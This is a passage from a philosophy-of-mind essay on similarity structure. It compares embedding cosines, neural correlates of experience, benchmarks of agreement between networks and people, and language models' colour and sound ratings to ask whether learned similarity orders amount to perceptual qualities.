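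Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training with dot products and then measuring similarity with cosines. Contrastive models such as CLIP divide each embedding by its length before they calculate the training error, so every embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1. Training cannot rescale the embeddings because that would move them off the sphere. Dividing by the length only after training does not help, because the rescaling has already changed the embeddings' directions.

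Bouhsine's proof has a gap. If the only embeddings on the sphere were (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), multiplying their first coordinates by 1.225 and their second by 0.707 would keep both at length 1 but change their cosine from 0 to 0.5. A third embedding such as (0.6, 0.8) would shrink to a length of 0.93, which rules this rescaling out. A real model has so many embeddings, pointing in so many directions, that the gap hardly matters. The cosine between two pictures' embeddings is therefore a definite fact about a trained contrastive model, though the network and anything connected to it may or may not use that fact.

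### A photograph archive and four criteria

The neuroscience of consciousness has a similar dispute. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, turn Lyre's claim about neural maps into a test. Under this test, brain activity underlies a kind of experience only if it preserves the similarities among those experiences. Activity in the visual area V4, for instance, resembles the colour circle more closely than activity in other areas does. Paßler and Doerig think such a match is not enough and propose four criteria for telling which structures could matter: sensitivity, organization, exploitation and contextualization.

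Suppose an archive stores embeddings of a million photographs. When someone submits a photograph, a program embeds it, calculates the cosine between the new embedding and each stored one, and displays the ten photographs with the highest cosines. Nothing else uses the embeddings.

Sensitivity requires that changes to a structure affect later processing. The spatial layout of nerve cells, such as the ring of patches in Ann's brain, fails this test, and so does the order in which the archive's disk stores the embeddings. The numbers in the embeddings pass because changing them changes which photographs appear.

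Organization also requires the difference to be systematic, with small changes having small effects. Paul Revere's code for the British advance in 1775, "one if by land, two if by sea", was not organized, because the number of lanterns had nothing to do with the two routes. It would have been organized if the brightness of a lantern had stood for the size of the army. The archive also meets this condition, since a small change to an embedding changes its cosines slightly and moves its photograph a few places up or down the list.

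The third criterion, exploitation, is more demanding because it requires later processing to use the relations among the states. Honeybees dance to tell one another where nectar is, and more wiggles mean a greater distance. The code is organized, but each bee responds to each dance separately and never compares two dances to work out how far apart two patches of flowers are. Paßler and Doerig also describe a "winner-takes-all" stage that reads a map of colour cells and passes on only the strongest signal. Red and orange light produce overlapping activity in the map, but after this stage orange is as different from red as it is from blue.

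The archive's program goes further than the bees because it compares embeddings, but it compares only the submitted photograph with the stored ones. The cosines between stored photographs, of which there are about 500 billion pairs, play no part in any search unless someone submits one of those photographs. A researcher who maps the whole archive therefore uses similarities that the program does not. If the program displayed only the closest photograph, it would use even less, since the display would be the same whether the runner-up had a cosine of 0.90 or 0.10.

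Rosenthal's method can give a different verdict here. If the colour cells are noisy, orange light will sometimes make a red cell win and almost never a blue one. The system's mistakes then place orange nearer to red than to blue, even though no later stage compares the colours. An experimenter could count JNDs from these mistakes, and on Rosenthal's account that count is the similarity. Paßler and Doerig would say that the system has discarded the similarity, because they require something in the brain to read the overlap as overlap, while Rosenthal requires only that it show up in discriminations.

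Contextualization concerns what a structure is about. A firefly's flash signals a mate to another firefly and a meal to a predator. Similarly, a two-dimensional space of brain activity could represent colour, with red–green and blue–yellow axes, or emotion, with unpleasant–pleasant and calm–excited axes. Only its connections to the rest of the brain determine which it represents. The archive's program would run unchanged if its numbers came from songs. The network that produced the numbers and the person looking at the screen tie them to photographs.

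Similarity in an embedding also depends on the program that uses it. If the submitted photograph is at (1, 0), a program that uses cosines ranks a photograph at (1, 0.1) above one at (3, 3), while one that uses dot products reverses the order.

Paßler and Doerig devised their criteria to find out which brain structures determine the content of an experience in someone who has experiences. An archive that met all four criteria would not necessarily have experiences. The criteria are useful here because they distinguish the similarities that an embedding's reader depends on from those that exist only for whoever calculates them, which are easy to find, by Newman's theorem.

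### Similarity that reaches the system's own decisions

In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) turn the same idea into a specification for machines. They want a definition of sentience precise enough for engineers to implement, partly so that nobody builds a sentient machine by accident. They call a machine functionally sentient if it processes sensory signals that are both "assertoric" and "qualitative".

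An assertoric signal is presented to a system as the truth about the world, and the system cannot simply discard it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them.

Demin and colleagues call a signal qualitative if it meets three conditions. It must have a place in a well-defined similarity structure, so that red, for example, is closer to pink than to blue. It must reflect the system's own state, not general knowledge about colours. The system must also be able to reflect and act on it immediately. They call a signal's similarities to all other signals its Similarity Profile.

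The first of these conditions is easy to meet, because every layer of a deep network supplies a similarity space. But Demin and colleagues stress that a system can have such a space without having access to it. The profile has to reach what they call the Central Processing System, the part that gathers information, reasons and chooses actions. They think language models have made it more realistic to find good candidates for this part. If vision passed on only the label "yellow cat", the central system could reason about the cat but would have no information about how close its yellow was to orange. They suggest sending it the location of each stimulus in the representation space, automatically and without effortful calculation.

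Demin and colleagues illustrate the requirement with pain. Suppose a machine detects a signal labelled "sharp pain" but cannot tell whether it is more like a dull pain, an itch or the stroke of a feather. They say this is not the kind of feeling that people care about. If the machine can place the signal among these other sensations, but it loses all influence once a check finds no injury, the signal is still not pain as people know it.

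The archive fails because it has no central system. Requiring one makes the account much stricter than the smooth-coding indicator, and also stricter than Rosenthal's account. In the experiments by Norman and colleagues, a hidden disc sped up responses and put people into a state they could not reflect on. The signal was therefore not qualitative in Demin and colleagues' sense, though Rosenthal says it had a mental quality. The disagreement is partly about words, because Demin and colleagues are defining functional sentience and do not claim that a machine with it would be conscious in the way people are.

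Their proposed implementation measures similarity by the ordinary distance between two locations in the space, and the film example shows a weakness in this. Suppose Cara and Dan are now two fruits that a robot sees, and films X and Y are two things its planner could do with them. The planner scores each action by the dot product of a fruit's location and the planner's weights for that action. Rescaling the locations and the weights in opposite directions changes the distance between the fruits from 2 to 0.2 without changing what the robot does. So the planner can have a stimulus's location without having the distance that was supposed to make up the stimulus's Similarity Profile.

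A planner would have to do something that depends on the similarity itself. Demin and colleagues mention an agent with red–green colour blindness, which benefits from knowing that it easily confuses red and brown things, although it also knows that they differ. If a robot tended to mix up two fruits and slowed down to check its camera whenever it saw either one, it would be using how alike they are *to it*. This use would fix a scale, because rewriting the robot's numbers does not change how often it mixes up the fruits.

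### How well embeddings predict what people find similar

Many researchers instead compare embeddings with people's judgements. *LipSim* (2023) describes two common tests. In one, people see a reference picture and two variations and choose the variation more like the reference. In the other, called a just-noticeable-difference (JND) test, they say whether the reference and one variation are the same or different, which is close to Rosenthal's procedure. Most published figures come from the first test or a similar one in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. Rosenthal would say that the first test and the odd-one-out test both require judgements of relative similarity, which still need explaining.

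Older measures of how alike two pictures look were simple formulas. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared them with distances between activations in networks such as VGG, and found that these distances predicted people's judgements much better. This held across network designs, and for some networks trained without labels. The paper concludes that perceptual similarity emerges in visual networks generally. Its measure, LPIPS, became a standard tool.

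In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues moved on to larger differences, such as pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects. They generated pictures that varied in these ways, collected people's choices and used these to tune a new similarity measure. The resulting collection, NIGHTS, has 20,019 sets of three pictures, according to *DiffSim* (2024). *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that, on these sets, adversarially trained networks match people's choices better than the ordinary versions do. That fits the finding that adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise.

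People's similarity judgements also depend on the respect in which they are asked to compare things. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million judgements of which of three pictures was the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Guessing would agree with a person 33.3 per cent of the time. LPIPS and DreamSim, which cannot take the named respect into account, agreed 46.2 and 50.5 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can, agreed 58.4 per cent of the time. Two people agreed with each other 67.5 per cent of the time, and a model that Wang and colleagues tuned on their own data came within 2.8 points of that.

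Even the tuned model could not fully separate one respect from another. When asked to compare pictures only by the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as closer to another pair of ducks than to a pair of something else, although the number was the same. A single similarity score for two photographs therefore averages over many similarity relations. This is less of a problem for the red in an experience of red than for a photograph of a street, but most embeddings represent things like streets.

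Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, changed the networks themselves. They fitted a linear transformation to the embeddings of a large vision model, the "teacher", so that distances matched people's odd-one-out choices among pictures of objects. The transformed teacher matched people's choices 61.7 per cent of the time on test data, against an estimated ceiling of 66.67 per cent. The researchers then used the teacher to label a huge number of new sets of three photographs and trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's similarities.

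They tested the networks on three kinds of new judgements. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| The three pictures | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different kinds of thing | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–58%, and one at 63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | about 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

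The biggest gains came from comparisons between very different things. Before the change, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals.

Networks can score above the human figure without judging similarity better than people. If four out of five people pick the same odd one out, two random answers agree 68 per cent of the time by the formula that Wang and colleagues use (0.8² + 0.2²), but a program that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 80 per cent of the time. A network trained on what people usually say will tend to match the average better than any individual does.

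### Qualities or good fitting

These results do not establish that a network which arranges pictures as people do has something like their qualities. One reason for caution is that researchers obtain the agreement by fitting a linear transformation of the embeddings to human judgements. If the embeddings of a set of objects are linearly independent, which is possible whenever there are at least as many dimensions as objects, a suitable linear transformation can move them into any arrangement. For example, it can send the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to any three points. Good agreement on the objects used for the fit would then not be evidence about the network, so only agreement on new judgements counts.

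Muttenthaler and colleagues have such evidence. People tended to take longer to choose among three pictures when a retrained network's similarities among them were more evenly balanced. For comparisons between broadly different things, the correlation was 0.48 to 0.51, compared with −0.01 to 0.18 before retraining. The retraining used the uncertainty of people's choices, which is related to response time, but not the response times themselves.

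Researchers also choose which part of a network to compare. The main analyses in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* use the layer of each network that best matches people. This was always the last layer for the convolutional networks (the family that includes VGG16), but a middle layer for another type of network, trained on pictures and text. If agreement with people showed where a network's qualities were, their location would depend on the network's design, and the evidence for that location would be that it matched people best.

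Networks can also agree with people about similarity for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices with 20 million choices derived from VGG16's activations. They explained each set of choices with a small set of properties, 68 for people and 70 for the network. The overall patterns of similarity correlated at 0.55. But people's properties mostly concerned what things are, such as animals or food, while the network's were more often visual, such as being round or green, or a mixture of both. One of the network's properties seemed to be "animal", but the researchers found that cages and mesh also scored highly on it.

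They then removed one property at a time and recorded how much each choice depended on it. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out for different reasons. So people and the network can score high on agreement and still differ in the states that, by the condition of mediation, would have to be the qualities.

If people choose the odd one out mainly by what things are, then training a network to match their choices, like training it to classify objects, mostly affects what Berger and Rosenthal would count as concepts rather than mental qualities. VGG16 relied more heavily on visual properties such as greenness, which are closer to what quality-space theory is about.

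Agreement with people is a poor test of having qualities. A colorimeter and a stored table of Ann's answers would both pass it. A honeybee would do badly on it, because it sees ultraviolet and cannot see deep red, but that is no reason to deny that it has colour qualities. Rosenthal's theory predicts this, because on that theory a creature's qualities depend on its own discriminations.

A more relevant test is whether changing the similarities changes what the system does. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the networks' embeddings before and after changing the similarities, using a single labelled example of each category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. A picture of a lizard works better as the one example of "animal" when lizards are near other animals. The classifier therefore uses the distances between embeddings, since they affect which new pictures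 it gets right. But the researchers added that classifier, and without it the network's new arrangement of lizards and fruit would have been available only to someone who calculated it.

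## Language models that rate colours they have not seen

Researchers have to calculate similarities from an embedding model, but they can ask a language model for them directly. A language model learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. Researchers can specify colours using the hex codes of web design, such as #FF0000 for a bright red. Each pair of characters gives the amount of red, green or blue in base 16, from 00 (none) to FF (255). If a researcher enters the codes for a red and an orange and asks how alike the colours are, a model that has processed only text will usually output a sensible number.

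### Ratings from text alone

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested this on colours, tastes and four kinds of sound. Each prompt described the task, showed three pairs with the ratings people had given them, and ended with a new pair for the model to rate. The researchers collected ten ratings per pair from each of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared each model's average ratings with human data.

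| Domain | Stimuli | Human data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | ratings | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones | confusions | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | ratings | 0.84 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | ratings | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours | confusions | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | ratings | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

Even the 0.57 for consonants is close to the ceiling, because people disagree about consonants enough that one half of the human raters predicted the other half at only 0.63. The researchers had only just collected the ratings for pitch and consonants, so the models could not have learned them in training. The colour ratings came from a classic experiment and may have been in the training text.

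People hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, and the models' similarity ratings also jumped at that interval. The models might have done this by looking up each frequency in a memorised table of musical notes. Marjieh and colleagues therefore shifted every frequency by a tenth of a semitone, so that none matched a standard note, and GPT-4's correlation rose slightly to 0.95.

They also checked whether GPT-4 was just doing arithmetic on the hex codes. When they replaced each code with the nearest colour name, such as "amber" or "azure", the correlation was 0.79. When they replaced each code with words that people associate with the colour, it was still 0.53.

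For loudness and taste, Marjieh and colleagues calculated the human similarities from earlier records of how often people mistook one stimulus for another, rather than from ratings. For example, if people take tone *x* for tone *y* on 20 per cent of trials, take *y* for *x* equally often, and are right on the other 80 per cent, the similarity is √(0.2 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.8)), or 0.25. Rosenthal would trust this evidence more than ratings, because it comes from discrimination. GPT-3.5 reproduced the loudness similarities well, even though it never received a tone and so could not mistake one for another.

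### Matching two colour spaces without labels

Two sets of colour ratings can correlate highly and still match poorly. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used 93 colours, which make 4,278 pairs. They had ratings of how different the colours look from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from hex codes. For comparison, they also calculated distances in RGB and LAB, two standard ways of describing a colour with three numbers.

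An ordinary correlation assumes that the model's red corresponds to people's red. Kawakita and colleagues removed the labels and looked for the pairing of colours that makes people's table of distances agree best with the model's. Suppose people put A and B 0.2 apart, B and C 0.5 apart, and A and C 0.6 apart. The model's unlabelled table has X and Y 0.5 apart, Y and Z 0.2 apart, and X and Z 0.6 apart. Pairing A with Z, B with Y and C with X makes every distance agree. Pairing A with X, B with Y and C with Z gives two errors of 0.3. The method measures disagreement by adding up the squares of such errors.

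With 93 colours, the number of possible pairings has 145 digits, so no computer can try them all. The program instead splits each colour among several partners and gradually shifts the shares to reduce the total error. It can get stuck on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 500 times from random starting points and kept the solution with the least error. They looked at the labels only after choosing that solution. A colour counted as matched if its largest share had gone to the same colour in the other table.

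| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Guessing would match one colour on average. LAB's correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4's, but LAB matched only four colours. GPT-4 therefore cannot simply have converted the codes into LAB and measured the distances.

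The method searches for the kind of pairing Newman used to define sameness of structure, but tolerates small errors. It would fail on the evenly spaced circle of eight hues even with perfect data, because 16 pairings preserve every distance. Picking one of these at random would match one hue in eight correctly on average, the same as guessing. GPT-4's matching of 85 colours is therefore good evidence that people's colour ratings are asymmetric enough to distinguish nearly every colour by its distances from the others. Rosenthal's argument that an inverted spectrum would show up in behaviour depends on a similar asymmetry, but in JNDs rather than averaged ratings.

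OpenAI has since replaced the models in both studies, and researchers have examined the activations inside newer models whose weights are public. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, prompted versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 3 with phrases such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A" and recorded the activations in every layer. In the early-to-middle layers, the activations for different codes formed a circle much like the human colour wheel. The circle faded in later layers, after a brief recovery in Qwen. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports the same rise and fall, and a better match with human colour space for descriptions that contain a basic colour word.

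Singh and Chopra warn that this is evidence of similar structure, not of human-like perception. They did not test whether the circle affects anything the models output. To show that the condition of mediation is met, someone would have to distort the circle and show that the ratings change with it.

### What a language model tells apart

A language model's stimuli are strings of characters. Hardly anyone could tell the greys #7F7F7F and #808080 apart, yet their codes differ in all six characters, while the codes for the grey #808080 and the purple #800080 differ in one. A model's activations differ for any two of these codes, so if we count the smallest changes it can register, the two greys are six steps apart, and the grey and the purple are only one step apart. As with the checksum program, this count reproduces the experimenter's way of measuring distance between strings and gives no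 information about colour.

The ratings are responses too, however, and an experimenter could build a space from them instead. A model will rate any of the 140 trillion possible pairs of codes, including pairs that nobody has written down, and its ratings have a graded order. The triviality objection therefore doesn't apply to them. GPT-4 rates red as closer to orange than to green, so the shuffled circle doesn't fit its ratings, just as it doesn't fit Ann's matches. Kleiner worries about systems that cannot point, but a researcher can still specify which relation she means by defining it as the rating the model gives.

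Still, Ann's responses depend on the light that reaches her, while the model's ratings repeat an order that other people's discriminations produced. Suppose a technician rewires a monitor so that #FF0000 appears green. Ann now matches that patch with the greens, but the model's ratings stay the same because no light reaches it. Now suppose that everyone who wrote the training text had been red–green colour-blind. The model could tell the codes apart just as well as before, but it would presumably rate many reds and greens as alike.

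We can call such an order *reported*. A similarity order among colours is *causally anchored* if it shows up in the system's own responses to colours. Demin and colleagues make the same distinction when they require similarity to reflect the system's own signals.

Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 standard colour chips and asked it to choose among 15 colour names, in English or in Russian, which has separate everyday words for dark and light blue. With the Russian prompt, GPT-4 divided the blues as Russian speakers do, though it drew the boundary in a somewhat different place. The codes were the same in both prompts, so the difference came from the language. GPT-4 named the colours less well when given other colour coordinates, probably because hex codes are common on web pages.

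Language also affects how people discriminate colours. Russian speakers are faster at telling two blues apart when the blues have different names in Russian. But this is a modest effect on an ability people have anyway, whereas the model's colour ratings depend entirely on text.

### Colour knowledge without colour vision

Some people also know about colours mainly from what others tell them. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, Shepard and Cooper asked people to rank all pairs of nine hues by similarity, once from the names alone and once from the colours themselves. Colour-blind people's rankings gave the normal colour circle when they worked from the names, but the circle collapsed along the red–green direction when they saw the colours. The circle for people with normal vision was the same both times. A colour-blind person's reported order can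 therefore disagree with their anchored order.

The six people in the study who had been blind from birth did worse. Their rankings separated warm colours from cool ones but showed almost no trace of a circle. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, repeated the test with 16 students blind from early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight at an average age of about 15, and 16 with normal vision. All three groups produced a colour circle, though the early-blind students swapped gold with yellow and purple with violet.

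The early-blind students agreed with one another much less. A two-dimensional map accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in their rankings, compared with 79 per cent for the sighted students. Ten of the 16 said they had not thought of a rainbow or colour wheel. They had learned about colours mostly from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress. Marmor concluded that they knew how colour words relate to one another but could not have pointed to the things the words describe if they had suddenly gained sight.

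Later papers also report that blind people's knowledge of colour is real but limited. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, 20 blind and 15 sighted adults all found "redder" most natural when comparing two red objects. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, blind people in an earlier study could mostly name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

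Some philosophers and computer scientists think that relations learned from text may be enough. Xie and Alanwar review the debate in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill locate meaning in the relations among a system's internal states, and think that a model can acquire many of these relations from text alone. Anders Søgaard argues that even what words refer to is probably learnable from text, because the patterns in which words occur together are stable across languages and kinds of data. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou and colleagues, 2021) supports this side with the finding that simple counts of which words occur together already arrange colour terms somewhat as people perceive them.

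A quality-space theorist should find this view attractive, since GPT-4's ratings are the kind of facts Clark would use to define orange. Kawakita and colleagues showed that these ratings are enough to identify each colour. If a mental quality is only a place in an order defined by such facts, it is hard to see what the model lacks.

Colour-blind people are the best reply to the claim that learning the order of the colours is enough for having colour qualities. They know from colour names that red and green are far apart, but a red patch and a green patch may look the same to them. If the learned order were enough, their red and green qualities would differ as much as Ann's, and they could use the difference to tell the patches apart. This shows only that the learned order does not give anyone colour qualities. It may still be enough for understanding the word "red". Xie and Alanwar hold a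 view of this kind, in which text contains the relations among words and the senses supply the content.

A defender of learned relations could say that colour-blind people have a perceptual order that overrides the one they learned, whereas a language model has only the learned order. But in that case the model's order is an order of concepts, which Berger and Rosenthal distinguish from qualities, and the lack of a perceptual order does not make it an order of qualities.

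### Models that also receive images

Many newer language models can also process pictures. An image encoder, a network like the ones that produce embeddings, turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with the text. Researchers can therefore show these models coloured patches and test which patches they can tell apart.

A model that receives exact pixel values could in principle separate any two colours. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* reports more than 68,000 trials in which Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the odd one out, say whether two patches were the same, or match one patch to another. CIEDE2000, a standard formula for colour differences as humans perceive them, predicted the models' performance better than any distance between pixel values. This is close to Rosenthal's procedure. The thresholds are those of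 the whole model, and the researchers did not have to assume an amount of noise, as they would with a classifier.

The encoders on their own seem less human-like. Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, tested 50 of them. Around each of 18 reference colours, they used CIEDE2000 to draw the region that people cannot distinguish from it, then sampled 250 colours inside the region and 250 outside. They compared the 250 colours inside the region with the 250 sampled colours whose embeddings were closest to that of the reference, dividing the number of colours in both sets by the number in either. A perfect score is 1, and the best encoder scored about 0.22.

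That figure is hard to interpret. A program that picked 250 of the 500 colours at random would get about 125 right and score 0.33 (125 shared colours out of 375). Either Ehab and colleagues calculated the score differently from how they describe it, or every encoder did worse than guessing. The second is hard to believe, since they also observe that the encoders' regions often point in the same direction as the human ones. Because their method always picks 250 colours, it also compares only the shapes of the regions and could not show whether an encoder discriminates more finely than people do.

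Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with people's similarity judgements of 93 colours. Only CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, matched people in detail, so some of what looks like a visual arrangement of colours may come from colour words.

When such a model rates two patches, it might use the distance between the encoder's numbers for them, or it might identify the patches as, say, red and orange and rate them as it would rate the words. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 when it received pictures of the colours and 0.79 when it received their names, which fits the second explanation but does not establish it. GPT-4 also improved on the earlier models by about as much for pitch and taste, where pictures are no help, as for colour.

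In other experiments the picture does influence the answer, though not always through the right part of the picture. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), a model said that a digit on a coloured background was green. It still answered "green" when the researchers recoloured the digit blue, but its answer changed when they changed the background. Xie and Alanwar gave six models pictures and text that disagreed. The models relied more on whichever source was more reliable, but they adjusted only 11 to 82 per cent as much as an ideal observer would. Many answers copied the text.

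Questions about familiar objects are even harder to interpret, since a model can answer "yellow" for a banana without using the picture. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that in some models, training the encoder together with a language model makes an object's usual colour harder to read from the encoder, but the information reappears on the language side. Colour words do not guarantee human-like choices either. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), some models that link pictures to words picked green for wheat and pink for ruby.

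A better test would use patches that share a name. If a model's ratings come from words, it should rate any two patches it calls "red" as about equally similar, however different the reds. Researchers could also retrain the encoder so that its numbers for red and orange patches end up far apart, while checking that the model still names both correctly. If the model still rated red and orange as similar, its ratings would come from text, as they do when it receives only hex codes. If the ratings fell, they would reflect how the colours are ordered in the input the model receives from the encoder, and researchers could check whether that order agrees with the model's thresholds.
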